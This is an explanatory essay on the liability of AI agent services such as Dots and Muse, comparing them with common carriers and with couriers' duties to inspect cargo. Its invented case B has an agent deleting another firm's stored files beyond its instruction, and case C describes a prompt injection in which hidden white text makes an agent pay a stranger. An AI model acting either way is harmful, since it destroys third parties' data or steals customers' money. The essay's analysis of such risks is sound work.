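# Common carrier law, the duty to inspect, and AI agent services

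## What is an AI agent service, and who can be harmed by one?

An AI agent service uses an AI model to carry out tasks for customers through tools such as a web browser, an email account, program code or a payment card. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent can also book a table, send a letter or pay a bill. The company that runs the service is the provider. Railways, telephone companies, internet hosts and banks also act for strangers on request, and the law had to settle how far each could stay neutral about what its customers were doing and how far it had to find out. Agent services now raise the same problem. Courts and legislators could treat providers as neutral carriers, which serve everyone and are not held responsible for what customers do, or as firms that must know their customers and look for misuse.

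Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, defines AI agents as systems that plan and carry out a sequence of actions for a user without continuous human supervision. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Kolt compares a language model to a copilot and an agent to an autopilot. He starts with Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, which ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as a person would. OpenAI now offers the public Dots, a set of always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Meta has a rival called Muse, and the startup Instinct sells a similar product.

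### One task from instruction to delivery

Suppose the owner of a small accountancy office in Ohio asks her dot to replace the office's broken printer by ordering a similar one for under $300. She is the customer. Her instruction gives a goal and a price limit, but leaves out which shop to use, which brands she dislikes and what should happen if the best match costs $310. She made some other choices earlier. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the customer chooses to connect, and the customer sets out what it may do on its own.

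Her message goes to software that OpenAI runs, which passes it to an AI model. The model by itself only produces output such as text. The software around it, which Interface calls scaffolding, turns that output into action. For example, the model requests a web page, the software opens the page and sends back the contents, and the model makes its next request. This loop repeats until the job is done. The customer doesn't need to know which model is being used. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI began in November to route different tasks to different models, some of which use less computing power than its most capable one.

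The dot can sign in to a shop's website with passwords that the customer keeps in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password, a separate product (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The shop therefore receives a login under the customer's name, but it did not ask for an agent and may not want one. Amazon, for example, stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

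*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) described the steps in a payment when OpenAI launched its payment feature in November. The customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card details. The shop takes the money and ships the printer.

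In this purchase, OpenAI is both the provider and the model developer, the company that made the underlying model. In much of the market these are two companies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes agent providers that largely take their models from outside developers or adapt open-source ones. This can make misuse harder to trace, because the developer may not know who the customer is. In its guidance to firms that build on its models, OpenAI recommends but does not require that they attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a string unique to each user, with the username or email address scrambled so that OpenAI does not learn it. At best, then, OpenAI can tell that one user of another firm's product keeps misbehaving, and only that firm can identify the user.

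The printer purchase also involves the shop, the password manager and the card network, which supply the tools and websites that the agent uses. Some of them already worry that an agent might buy the wrong item, or that the customer might overspend or later claim she never authorised the purchase. Fortune (2026) reported these concerns when Visa was preparing for purchases by ChatGPT agents. Visa decided to keep its existing rules, which depend on whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. Those rules cover disputes over card payments, but they do not help third parties, meaning people other than the customer and provider who are affected by the agent's actions.

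### How many people use them

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse*). By 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on a call (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). About a quarter of them now use it daily, according to a Ukrainian report on the same call, which would be some 2.5 million people (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). Internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch showed that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one instruction a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way (The Information, *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*).

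These people trust Muse with their money and email. It makes purchases through Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts, and its popular uses include connecting it to email and calendars. Сизов adds that more than a quarter of the engaged users who bought things through Muse had an average purchase above $200. Meta plans to keep the service free for most people and take a share of the sales made through it.

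The public figures for Dots concern who can get it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, announced that Dots was available worldwide to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan. Individuals had previously needed the $100 Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though most of them have no dot.

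### Three ways to do harm

Three invented cases will serve as tests. They differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm.

In case A the customer is the wrongdoer. He opens an account with an agent service, uploads a list of 5,000 firms and has the agent email each of them a forged invoice for toner that nobody ordered. The agent does exactly what he told it to, and some bookkeepers pay. A patient crook could have done the same with a mailing list and a word processor, but the agent works faster and writes 5,000 plausible letters, each slightly different. The firms cannot tell that an agent wrote to them. Interface treats this invisibility as an obstacle to liability in its own right, since people who do not know they are dealing with an agent cannot hold its developer or operator to account.

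In case B nobody intends any harm. A small software company wants to cut its monthly bill for rented cloud servers and storage, so it gives an agent that instruction and its login. The agent finds a large store of files that no program has opened for months and deletes it. The files belonged to another company, which had paid the software company to keep them. Nobody had asked for the deletion or ruled it out. The instruction leaves as much open about which means are acceptable as Kolt's more ambitious example, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It is also hard to say whose mistake the deletion was, because the developer trained the model, the provider built the scaffolding, and the customer handed over a login with the power to delete. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem.

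Case C has an outside attacker. A customer asks the agent to look up a heating engineer's bill and pay it. The page that the agent opens contains a line of white text on a white background, which a human visitor would not notice, telling any AI system that reads it to send the money to a different account. The model receives the customer's words and the page's words through the same loop, and here it treats the hidden line as an instruction and pays a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An approval screen like the one in the printer purchase might catch it, if the customer looks closely at the payee. But Constantin reported that OpenAI expects customers to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. A theft within those limits would then go through without anyone checking it.

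### Who pays, and on what ground

The customer in case C can start with its contract with the provider. The 5,000 firms in case A and the owner of the files in case B have no such contract, so any claim they bring against the provider would rely mainly on tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation without a contract.

Such a claim usually rests on negligence, meaning that a person or company failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. Much depends on whether a reasonable person in the same position could have foreseen that kind of harm. Courts judge what care was reasonable by looking at industry standards, research and official guidance, and Interface notes that the standard changes as understanding of the risks improves. A court may expect a safety check in a few years that is unusual now. The injured party normally has to prove the carelessness, so the owner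 of the deleted files would have to prove something about software it has never seen.

Strict liability removes that burden, because the defendant is liable even if it behaved reasonably. Courts apply the rule to abnormally dangerous activities and, in the United States, to many product defects, where the injured person can claim against any link in the supply chain. Services usually fall under negligence instead. Software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. They also report the main argument for strict liability, which is that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Customers can hardly tell whether an agent has a defect and could seldom repair one. But providers cannot foresee every use customers will make of an agent, and they do not want to carry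 a risk they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian suggest that provider and customer divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is initially liable. That may work for the provider and customer, but third parties have no say in the contract.

Secondary liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. The most familiar kind is vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for what an employee does as part of the job, but generally not for what an independent contractor does. An employer's carelessness in hiring or supervising is its own ordinary negligence, which is a separate ground of liability. It is unclear whether an AI agent fits this scheme. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and software cannot agree to anything. If the software cannot commit a wrong either, there may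 be no wrong in case B for anyone else to be liable for. Case A is more conventional because the customer is a fraudster, and a court would ask what the provider had to do with the fraud.

The answer often depends on what the provider knew. A business has actual knowledge of a fact if it knew it, and constructive knowledge if a reasonable business in its position would have known it, whether or not this one did. If a provider's employee reads a complaint about the toner invoices and closes the ticket, the provider has actual knowledge. If 300 such complaints sit unopened in its mailbox for abuse reports, a court could well find constructive knowledge.

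Agent services make both ideas harder to apply. A provider's systems may process the full text of all 5,000 invoices without any employee reading them, and it is unclear whether a company knows what only its software has processed. A provider can also design its service so that it sees less of the content. Zuckerberg has said that a coming version of Muse, the "Muse Confidential VM", will prevent even Meta from viewing users' content, as Сизов reported. That would protect honest customers' privacy, and Meta would also know much less about the content its service handles.

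### Two questions

Deciding whether a provider should count as a neutral carrier means deciding both whom it must serve and what it must check. A duty to serve, the defining duty of a common carrier, requires the provider to accept customers without unreasonable discrimination. A duty to inspect requires it to examine what a customer sends or does, before or during the service. A know-your-customer duty also concerns what the provider must check, since it requires a business to establish who the customer is and whether the customer's business is plausible.

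Whether a provider must accept every customer is a separate question from whether it must inspect what its customers do. The word "neutral" blurs the two by suggesting that a business which takes everyone inspects nothing. An airline sells seats to the public at large, and its passengers still walk through a metal detector. The owner of an office building may choose her tenants and never open their mail. An agent provider could likewise have to accept every customer and still have to watch for forged invoices, as long as it may cut off a customer who sends them. Or it could be free to turn people away and have no duty to monitor the customers it accepts.

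Vetting customers also prevents only some harms. A provider that had looked into the man in case A might have refused him an account. In cases B and C the customers were honest, so even thorough vetting would not have prevented either loss.

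## What does common carrier status require, and what does it protect?

A common carrier is a business that offers transport or transmission to the public and must serve anyone who asks on reasonable terms. English judges developed most of the idea long before railways, in disputes over a horse, some brandy and a stolen letter. Carriers of goods had heavier liability than almost any other trade, although people arguing about technology companies often use the term for a business that nobody can sue over what it carries.

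### From the ferry to the railway

In 1348 a ferryman on the Humber overloaded his boat, and a customer's mare died. The king's judges allowed the owner's claim, even though the rules of the time required a sealed contract or the use of force, and the case involved neither. Teddy Ray's *Off the Rails* (2024) treats the case as the first in a line of decisions that held people liable for doing a job badly after taking it on.

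A customer suing over careless work normally had to prove a specific promise. Judges dropped that requirement for the "public callings", which included innkeepers, carriers, tailors, surgeons and farriers, because anyone who offered their services to the public had in effect already promised to work with care. Scholars still disagree about whether all these trades also had to accept every customer. Innkeepers did, and in 1694 a court held a carrier liable for refusing goods. By the nineteenth century, only innkeepers and carriers had a duty to serve under judge-made law.

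The best-known statement of that duty comes from Lane v. Cotton (1701). The plaintiff had put eight Exchequer bills, a kind of government note, into a letter from London to Worcester. Someone opened the letter in the post office and took the bills, and the plaintiff sued the two heads of the service. Chief Justice Holt thought he should win, and wrote that people who take up a public trade must serve everyone "to the utmost extent of that employment". But the law report, *Lane v Sir Robert Cotton and Sir Thomas Frankland*, records that the other three judges found for the postmasters. Ray wrongly describes the case as a win for the sender. Holt's sentence is a remark in a dissent, in a case where nobody had refused a customer.

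Two years later, in Coggs v. Bernard, Holt set out the carrier's liability for goods, again in a case that did not require it. Bernard had promised to move some barrels of brandy from one cellar to another without pay and spilled several gallons, according to Quimbee's *Coggs v. Bernard*. He was not a carrier by trade, and he lost because he had been careless. Holt added that people who carried goods for pay as a public employment were liable for them even if they had not been careless, except for "acts of God and the enemies of the king". His reason, which he had given in Lane, was that a dishonest carrier could arrange his own robbery and the owner would have no way to prove it.

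Lord Mansfield's court applied the rule in 1785 to a fire that was not the carrier's fault, and Mansfield called the carrier "in the nature of an insurer". In *Elliott v. Rossell* (1813), a dispute over a cargo of ashes bound for Montreal, a New York court described the rule as long settled and held that carriers by land and by water both warranted safe delivery.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, traced carriers' strict liability to a period when only the person holding the goods, the bailee, could sue a thief, rather than to fear of dishonest carriers. He argued in *The Bailee at Common Law*, a lecture in *The Common Law* (1881), that because the owner could not sue, the bailee had to make good the loss. Holmes found the same logic in a 1455 case about a prison escape. The court said that the jailer was liable for a prisoner whom English rebels had freed, because in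 theory he could sue them, but not for one whom a French army had freed. That distinction is the origin of the exception for the king's enemies. Owners later gained their own right to sue, so the old reason disappeared, but carriers remained strictly liable. If a sound policy justified singling them out, Holmes wrote, "it has never yet been stated", and he thought courts might well hesitate to extend the term "common carrier".

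American courts and legislatures extended the duties of common carriers. Illinois capped what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge for storage, and the owners objected that the warehouses were private property. In Munn v. Illinois (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the law. It compared the owners to common carriers and held that their property had become "affected with a public interest" because the whole community depended on it. Congress followed with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required railways to charge reasonable rates, forbade them to favour some shippers over others and created a federal commission to enforce the rules. Railways must still provide service on reasonable request, charge reasonable rates and treat similar customers alike, according to the International Center for Law & Economics in *Common Carrier Obligations for Rail Carriers*.

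### Who counts as a carrier

In 1850 an English court said that a bargeman was a common carrier if he "holds himself out to carry goods for everyone as a business". The case concerned a merchant's figs, lost when a steamer ran down the barge carrying them, and the bargeman was liable regardless of fault only if he was a common carrier. Holding oneself out means offering a service to the public on standard terms. A haulier who negotiates each job separately is a private carrier and may choose his customers.

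This test is easy to apply, but critics say it is just as easy to escape. A firm that does not want the duty can announce that it chooses its customers. A company that signs up subscribers weeks in advance could do this, but an inn hardly could, since it depended on strangers who arrived at night without notice.

American communications lawyers take their definition of a common carrier from two federal appeals court decisions about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The later one is *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), often called NARUC. The FCC had ordered cable television companies to lease out part of their capacity and had barred the states from regulating two-way data services on it. Congress did not let the FCC regulate carriers operating within a single state, so the result depended largely on whether the cable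 companies would be acting as carriers.

The court set two conditions for common carrier status. The business must undertake "to carry for all people indifferently", and it must let its customers "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". The first condition depends on what the business actually does, so a company that makes individual decisions about whom to serve is not a common carrier, while a specialist business that only a few people could ever use may be one. The court also applied the status to particular activities rather than whole companies, so a cable operator could be a common carrier for its leased data lines but not for its television programmes.

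Munn seemed to offer a much broader test, whether a business was "affected with a public interest," and for decades courts used it to decide that telephone companies were carriers because the public needed them. But the public has an interest in most businesses, including bakeries. In 1934 the Supreme Court said in Nebbia v. New York that the phrase meant only that the legislature could subject a business to ordinary regulation. Since then, states have not had to show that a seller resembles a carrier in order to cap its prices.

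Market power is now the most commonly proposed test for whether large technology companies are common carriers. Justice Clarence Thomas listed it among the possible justifications in a 2021 opinion, and Ohio sued that year to have Google's search engine declared a common carrier. Dave Yost, Ohio's attorney general at the time, argued that a company able to "stack the deck" hurts consumers and competition, as quoted in his office's *AG Yost Appeals Ruling in Google Common Carrier Case* (2025).

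Ohio lost its appeal to have Google search treated as a common carrier in June 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reports that search failed both parts of Ohio's traditional test, which requires a service to carry something and to serve the public indifferently. Google assembles a new page of results for each query, and the judges wrote that traditional carriers "do not create the cargo they transport". They accepted that Google was enormously influential but held that size alone did not entitle a court to act, and they left any wider regulation to the legislature. Eric Goldman's blog has long opposed such claims, and its post *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026) calls the opinion thorough and persuasive. Bloomberg Law's *Ohio's Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reports that the presiding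 judge wondered at the April hearing whether a win for Ohio might also open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation.

History is also evidence against market power as the test. Ray finds no sign that English law ever excused an innkeeper from the duty to serve because another inn was nearby.

### Ray's two tracks

Ray thinks the mistake is searching for a single test. In his account, two kinds of business came under similar duties for different reasons, and courts confused the two once railways turned out to be both.

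Track one comes from the public callings. It covers inns, and businesses that offer to carry any passenger or to take charge of anyone's goods and deliver them. The law protected their customers because a traveller could end up stranded and a shipper could not watch the goods. Track two covers businesses that have accepted a privilege only government can give: a legal monopoly, the use of public land or the power to take private land, or public money. The leading case is Allnutt v. Inglis (1810), about a London dock company with the sole right to store imported wine. Lord Ellenborough held that the company had to charge reasonable rates, and suggested that the duty might end if the Crown let other warehouses into the trade.

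| | Track one | Track two |
|---|---|---|
| What a court would ask about a new industry | Does the firm offer to everyone, as a business, to carry passengers or to take charge of goods and deliver them? | Has the firm accepted a monopoly, rights over land, or public money from the state? |
| Must it serve all comers? | Yes | Yes |
| What it may charge | A reasonable price | Rates that courts or legislators can regulate |
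| Liability for what it carries | Strict, with narrow exceptions | Only for carelessness |

A drone delivery company that accepts any package at a posted price belongs on track one from its first flight, however small it is. A company that flies only for three hospitals under negotiated contracts does not. If the city then gave that second company the only landing sites, it would be on track two and would have to serve other customers.

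Telegraph companies are the hard case, and Ray draws much of his argument from them. In 1866 a New York court heard a suit by customers who had wired an order for $700 of gold and ended up with $7,000 worth. They argued that the company was a common carrier and so could not limit its liability by a notice on its forms. The court disagreed because a telegraph company holds no property that it could lose or steal. The Supreme Court took the same view in Primrose v. Western Union (1894). Telegraph companies had to serve everyone alike, but they did not insure the messages.

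Ray's scheme explains that result by the fact that telegraph companies ran their wires over public land. But the Court in Primrose based the duty to serve on the company's "public employment", which has more to do with offering a service to the public than with using public land. Ray deals with this by also treating telegraph companies as public accommodations, a further class that includes any business open to the public. He also has to say that the Supreme Court was using loose language in 1926 when it called a telegraph company a common carrier. His track one would exclude every communications business, while the court in NARUC applied the holding-out test to them directly. Ray answers that Congress may define "carrier" as it likes within a statute but cannot remove a company's constitutional rights by relabelling it. This answer matters most when a company objects that a duty to serve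 would force it to spread speech it rejects, and is less helpful for working out what an ordinary delivery firm owes its customers.

### What a carrier must do, and when it may refuse

A carrier could avoid its duty to serve by setting an impossibly high price, so it must also charge reasonable rates. Yoo (2014), in *From Common Carriage to Expert Regulator*, concludes that a ban on discrimination leads to price regulation, and that the arrangement works best where the product is uniform and the technology is stable. Carriers may still charge different prices for different services, and the NARUC court also allowed lower rates for non-commercial users. But a New Jersey court ruled in 1874 against a railway that gave some companies better rates than others.

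Carriers never had to accept customers who would not pay or for whom they had no room. In an 1835 case about a steamboat, Justice Story also allowed the owners to refuse passengers who broke reasonable rules, made disturbances or had characters that were "doubtful or dissolute or suspicious". The last ground made it easy for a prejudiced owner to exclude people, and states began passing public accommodations laws in 1865 partly to secure equal access for Black citizens.

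Courts rejected other excuses for refusing service. An English innkeeper could not turn away a guest for arriving after midnight on a Sunday, and a South Carolina telephone company in 1901 could not cut off a man for breaking his promise to use no other company.

The FCC regulations in the NARUC case required cable companies to lease channels on a first-come, first-served basis and to prohibit gambling and obscenity on them. The court classified the leased two-way service as common carriage despite these limits on use.

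### A lost parcel and a criminal parcel

Suppose a jeweller hands a $4,000 ring to a courier that takes parcels from anyone. Armed robbers stop the van and take the ring, and the driver could not have prevented it. Under Holt's rule the courier owes the jeweller $4,000, even if it proves that the driver was careful. It would owe nothing if lightning had burned the van. Today statutes and contracts often let carriers cap the sum, but the default is still liability without fault.

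The same van carries another customer's sealed box of counterfeit heart pills. The courier delivers it on time to a man who takes the pills and falls ill. Holt's rule does not help him, because the courier did not lose the box. His complaint is about the sender's wrong, and to recover from the courier he would need some ground for holding it responsible too. The courier did not know what was in the box and did not help choose it.

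The courier's common carrier status determines who bears the loss of the ring, but its responsibility for the pills depends on what it knew and controlled. A private haulier with three regular customers would be no more to blame for the pills than the courier, provided it knew nothing about them. The haulier would generally be better off over the ring, since it would have to pay only if it had been careless or had promised to pay. If the sender had told the courier's clerk what the box contained and the clerk had accepted it anyway, the courier could not defend itself by pointing out that it serves the public.

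The duty to serve helps justify the protection, because a business that must take everyone's messages could hardly operate if it were also liable for every lie in them. In a 1940 case about a libellous telegram, a federal appeals court said the company's immunity had to be broad enough for the company to work "efficiently and with dispatch". Some scholars instead derive the duty from the protection. Adam Candeub, for example, argues that internet platforms owe a duty to serve because Congress has shielded them from certain lawsuits. Ray replies that telephone companies had to serve everyone because of their franchises, and that limits on their liability came later.

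Carriers cannot always defend themselves by saying they did not know what they were carrying, because shipping statutes require them to find out some things about their cargo. This defence also gets weaker the more a business shapes what it delivers, so a courier that packed a box of pills itself could not claim that the pills were someone else's cargo.

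## When must a shipping company look inside a package or know who sent it?

In April 1866 a box of nitroglycerine exploded in the San Francisco office of Wells, Fargo & Co., an express carrier, and killed everyone in the room. The owner of the building sued, and in 1872 the Supreme Court held that a carrier does not have to know what is in a box it carries if nothing about the box is suspicious. Congress and federal agencies have since added duties for particular cargoes, but most of those duties still depend on what a carrier knew or should have noticed.

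### The Nitro-Glycerine Case

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *The Nitro-Glycerine Case*, a man brought the box to a New York pier on a sailing day, when the company did not accept freight. It weighed 329 pounds and had no straps or markings. An employee let him leave it at his own risk and had it strapped and addressed at his expense. Two days later a clerk gave him a receipt. Nobody asked what was inside. By the time the box reached San Francisco, it was leaking something that looked like sweet oil. Wells, Fargo took damaged boxes to its office to determine who was responsible for the damage, and a worker there opened this one with a mallet and chisel.

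The company paid for repairs to the rooms it rented. Parrot, the landlord, also wanted it to pay for the damage to the rest of his property. His lawyers argued that a carrier must know what it ships, and that this box should have made the staff suspicious anyway because it arrived at the wrong time, without straps, from a man whose name nobody took. The trial court had found nothing suspicious about the box, and the Supreme Court relied on that finding. Few people outside laboratories had heard of nitroglycerine. Another shipment had destroyed a steamer at Aspinwall, on the coast of Panama, eight days earlier, but the news had not reached San Francisco.

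Justice Field based his answer to the broader argument on the carrier's duty to serve. If the law treated carriers as knowing the contents of every package, they would need the right to refuse any package they had not checked, and to look inside because they could not simply trust the sender. Field thought this would cause "great inconvenience, and would seldom lead to any good". He concluded that a carrier did not have to know what was in an ordinary package and could not demand to be told before accepting it. A carrier with good reason to think a package was dangerous could refuse it until it learned more.

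The rule therefore protected only carriers that were ignorant of the danger. Field wrote that the same conduct could be extreme care or gross negligence, depending on what a person knew. The explosions made nitroglycerine's dangers widely known, so a carrier that opened a similar leaking box with a mallet a few years later would have had a much weaker defence. Field also limited his rule to cases without "special legislation", which left Congress free to require more.

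### Relying on the shipper's word

Federal rules on hazardous materials now require more, mostly from the shipper. Suppose a factory sends a drum of paint thinner by truck. The factory must identify the hazard class, use suitable packaging, mark and label the drum, and describe it on a shipping paper. The trucking company may not carry the drum unless all this has been done properly, but it does not have to test the liquid. Under 49 CFR 171.2(f), it may rely on information from the shipper or an earlier carrier unless it knows, or a reasonable person taking reasonable care would know, that the information is wrong.

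Under this reliance rule, the company that already knows what the chemical is must identify it, and the carrier is left to notice when something does not fit.

In a formal interpretation, *Hazardous Materials* (1998), the Research and Special Programs Administration, then part of the Department of Transportation, explained how much a carrier must notice. Civil penalties apply only to someone who breaks the rules "knowingly", but under the statute that includes constructive as well as actual knowledge. A carrier therefore may not ignore "readily apparent facts".

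For declared goods, the agency reprinted a 1977 letter on what airlines must check. Under the letter, an airline must compare the package with the shipping paper and look for leaks and damaged packaging. It does not have to check whether the packaging meets the technical standards that apply to the shipper. But if the paper lists one drum and two arrive, the airline cannot rely on the shipper's certificate.

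Undeclared goods are harder, because the carrier has no hazard description to compare with the box. The agency rejected the view that a carrier could act knowingly only when papers or labels disclosed the hazard, since that would have protected carriers most when their customers lied. It also declined to list the warning signs, because it considered the possible facts innumerable. Instead, carriers must train the employees who accept packages to recognise suspicious ones, and must follow up when they do. If a box declared as books smells of petrol, the clerk has to ask about it. A carrier that is truly innocent owes no civil penalty, and the department generally pursues whoever first sent the shipment.

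The rule still works this way. In March 2026 a man in Utah asked the agency's successor, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), about trucking companies that make drivers verify that shipping papers are correct. PHMSA replied in August, in *Interpretation Response #26-0043* (2026), that the shipper is responsible for classifying the goods accurately. PHMSA expects drivers, who must be trained for their role, to check the papers for apparent problems, such as a missing basic description.

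A clerk or driver can do these checks in a minute or two. They catch careless shippers and clumsy liars, but a shipper who packs a chemical in a clean, dry box and calls it kitchenware will usually get past them.

### Cargo on passenger planes

A wrong description of cargo can be fatal on an aircraft. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed near Miami after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. The hold contained old oxygen generators, which can produce intense heat, but the paperwork described them as empty canisters. Two months later TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island. Investigators eventually attributed the explosion to a fuel tank, but early suspicion of a bomb put air cargo security on the political agenda.

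The government's first response was to check senders. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Air Cargo Shipments, Operations, and Facilities*, updated in 2018, traces the known-shipper programme to these years. Airlines and freight forwarders (firms that combine many customers' packages into larger loads) reviewed the security practices of their regular customers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the programme in 2001 and created a national database in 2006, which came to list millions of shippers. A company must be in the database to send cargo on a passenger plane.

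A carrier can know the shipper without knowing what is in a particular package. A dishonest employee could hide a bomb in a well-known company's package, or someone could add one on the way to the airport. In 2007 Congress required physical screening of half the cargo on passenger planes by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010. Approved methods include X-rays, chemical swabs for explosives, trained dogs and opening the box by hand. Under the law, checking documents or confirming that the shipper is known does not count as screening.

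The law did not specify who had to do the screening. Passenger planes carried about 7.6 million pounds of cargo a day, much of it packed on large pallets that no approved machine could scan. The TSA thought that unpacking the pallets at airports would cause long delays, so it created the voluntary Certified Cargo Screening Program, which let manufacturers, warehouses and forwarders screen goods before they went on pallets. Participants had to put their staff through security checks, use approved methods and protect the screened goods from tampering until they reached the plane.

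About five weeks before the deadline, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Aviation Security* (2010) that few shippers had joined. The TSA had hoped that shippers and independent screening firms would screen about a third of the cargo, but in March 2010 they screened 2%. Airlines, forwarders and others brought the total screened to 68%. Airlines were mostly screening for free, both to keep customers in a weak economy and because, until the full requirement took effect, they could choose the boxes that were easiest to check. Shippers therefore had little reason to buy screening equipment.

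GAO also found problems with the screening itself. One forwarder had put together its training materials from the internet. Between a quarter and a third of the certified facilities had not yet had a full TSA inspection. A government pilot study had found that swabbing the outside of a package was a poor way to detect explosives inside, although TSA officials disputed this. The TSA did not verify the screening figures companies reported.

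The TSA later announced that the industry had met the August 2010 deadline for cargo loaded in the United States, but not for cargo arriving from abroad. The agency based this on industry data, so GAO's objection to unverified figures applies here too. By 2018, the Congressional Research Service described full screening as a requirement for inbound passenger flights as well.

A plot in October 2010 showed the limits of screening. Al-Qaeda hid explosives in printer cartridges and sent two packages from Yemen to Chicago. British officials reportedly searched one of them by eye and with dogs and detection equipment, and found nothing. They discovered the bomb on a second search, after an informer had tipped off the authorities. The other package had already flown on two passenger planes.

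Testing has remained difficult. When the TSA tried out a new kind of scanner at cargo sites in 2020 and 2021, it could not use live explosives, so it measured image quality with the manufacturer's test kit. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) reported that the TSA never confirmed that a good score on the kit meant the scanner would detect a bomb. The TSA therefore had weaker evidence about what screening would catch than about whether it was taking place.

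### What the screening cost

The TSA's *Air Cargo Screening* (2011) estimated that the certified programme would cost about $1.8 billion over ten years, before discounting. Companies would spend nearly $1.4 billion on screening and lose another $377 million through delays. The TSA would spend $73 million, about 4% of the cost of a duty that Congress had imposed.

Making airlines do all the screening would have cost $3.5 billion. The TSA's higher estimate for the certified programme, which added up each participant's expenses, was $2.3 billion, so letting others screen earlier still looked much cheaper. A drug manufacturer can check a box while packing it, whereas an airline has to take a pallet apart and may damage the goods. These forecasts were rough, since two years earlier the TSA had expected the airline-only option to cost $11.1 billion.

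The agency could not measure how much the programme reduced the risk of terrorism, so it calculated how often the programme would have to prevent an attack to justify its cost. It assumed a plane with 119 people on board and valued each life at $6 million, the Department of Transportation's standard figure. Adding $18.5 million for the plane brought the total loss to $732.5 million. The programme's annualised cost was $178.1 million, so it would break even if it prevented one such bombing every 4.1 years.

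Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on how many attacks would happen without the rule. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2018 that nobody had ever successfully bombed a passenger plane using air cargo. That could mean the threat was small or that security had deterred attackers. The TSA also left out wider economic damage, such as losses from people giving up flying. Including it would make the rule easier to justify.

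### Pills that look legal

Prescription drugs created a different problem, because opening the package might not help. A bottle of diazepam, a sedative, looks the same whether a doctor examined the patient or a website sold it after an online questionnaire. The difference is in the prescription, which the courier never sees, but the courier can learn about its customer.

In March 2013, UPS settled with prosecutors, who said that from 2003 to 2010 some of its employees had known that internet pharmacies were shipping drugs without valid prescriptions, and that the company had no procedures for closing their accounts. UPS agreed to give up $40 million in payments from these pharmacies and set up a compliance programme, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *UPS Agrees To Forfeit $40 Million In Payments From Illicit Online Pharmacies*,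 2013). UPS said it had a responsibility to help curb these sales (Pharmaceutical Commerce, *DoJ praises company for being a "good corporate citizen"*). No court ruled on whether UPS had broken the law.

FedEx contested the charges after a San Francisco grand jury indicted it in July 2014 for conspiring with two groups of internet pharmacies. The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) *FedEx Indicted For Its Role In Distributing Controlled Substances And Prescription Drugs* (2014) summarised the allegations. The DEA, the Food and Drug Administration and members of Congress had warned the company since at least 2004. Couriers in Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia reported that people were stopping their trucks to demand pills, or waiting by the carload in parking lots. FedEx responded by holding some packages at its stations for customers to collect.

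The most damaging allegation was that in 2004 FedEx began requiring its credit department to approve every online pharmacy before opening an account, because government raids kept closing these pharmacies and leaving FedEx with unpaid bills. If that is right, FedEx could identify these customers when its own income was at risk. But the policy showed only that online pharmacies were risky as a group, and some of them were legal.

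Prosecutors estimated that FedEx gained at least $820 million, and a conviction could have brought a fine of twice that. According to the Reuters article *FedEx faces US criminal charges over online pharmacies*, the company replied that prosecutors were asking it to take responsibility for the legality of millions of packages a day. A new indictment in August raised the number of counts from 15 to 18.

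FedEx's main legal defence was that federal drug laws exempt common carriers that handle controlled substances in the normal course of business. In May 2015 Judge Charles Breyer refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Courthouse News' *Carrier Status No Shield in FedEx Drug Case* quotes him describing a drug dealer who registers as a carrier to "go rogue", a result he thought Congress could not have intended. He still called the prosecution fairly novel, and said it would depend on the company's state of mind rather than on whether it had delivered the drugs.

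The government then lost much of its case through a drafting mistake. Prosecutors had agreed with Federal Express Corp., the delivery subsidiary, to pause the five-year time limit for bringing charges, but the agreement did not cover the parent company or another subsidiary. In March 2016 Breyer dismissed 14 counts against those two companies, leaving four, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ dismisses last of the drug trafficking charges against FedEx* (2016) and Courthouse News.

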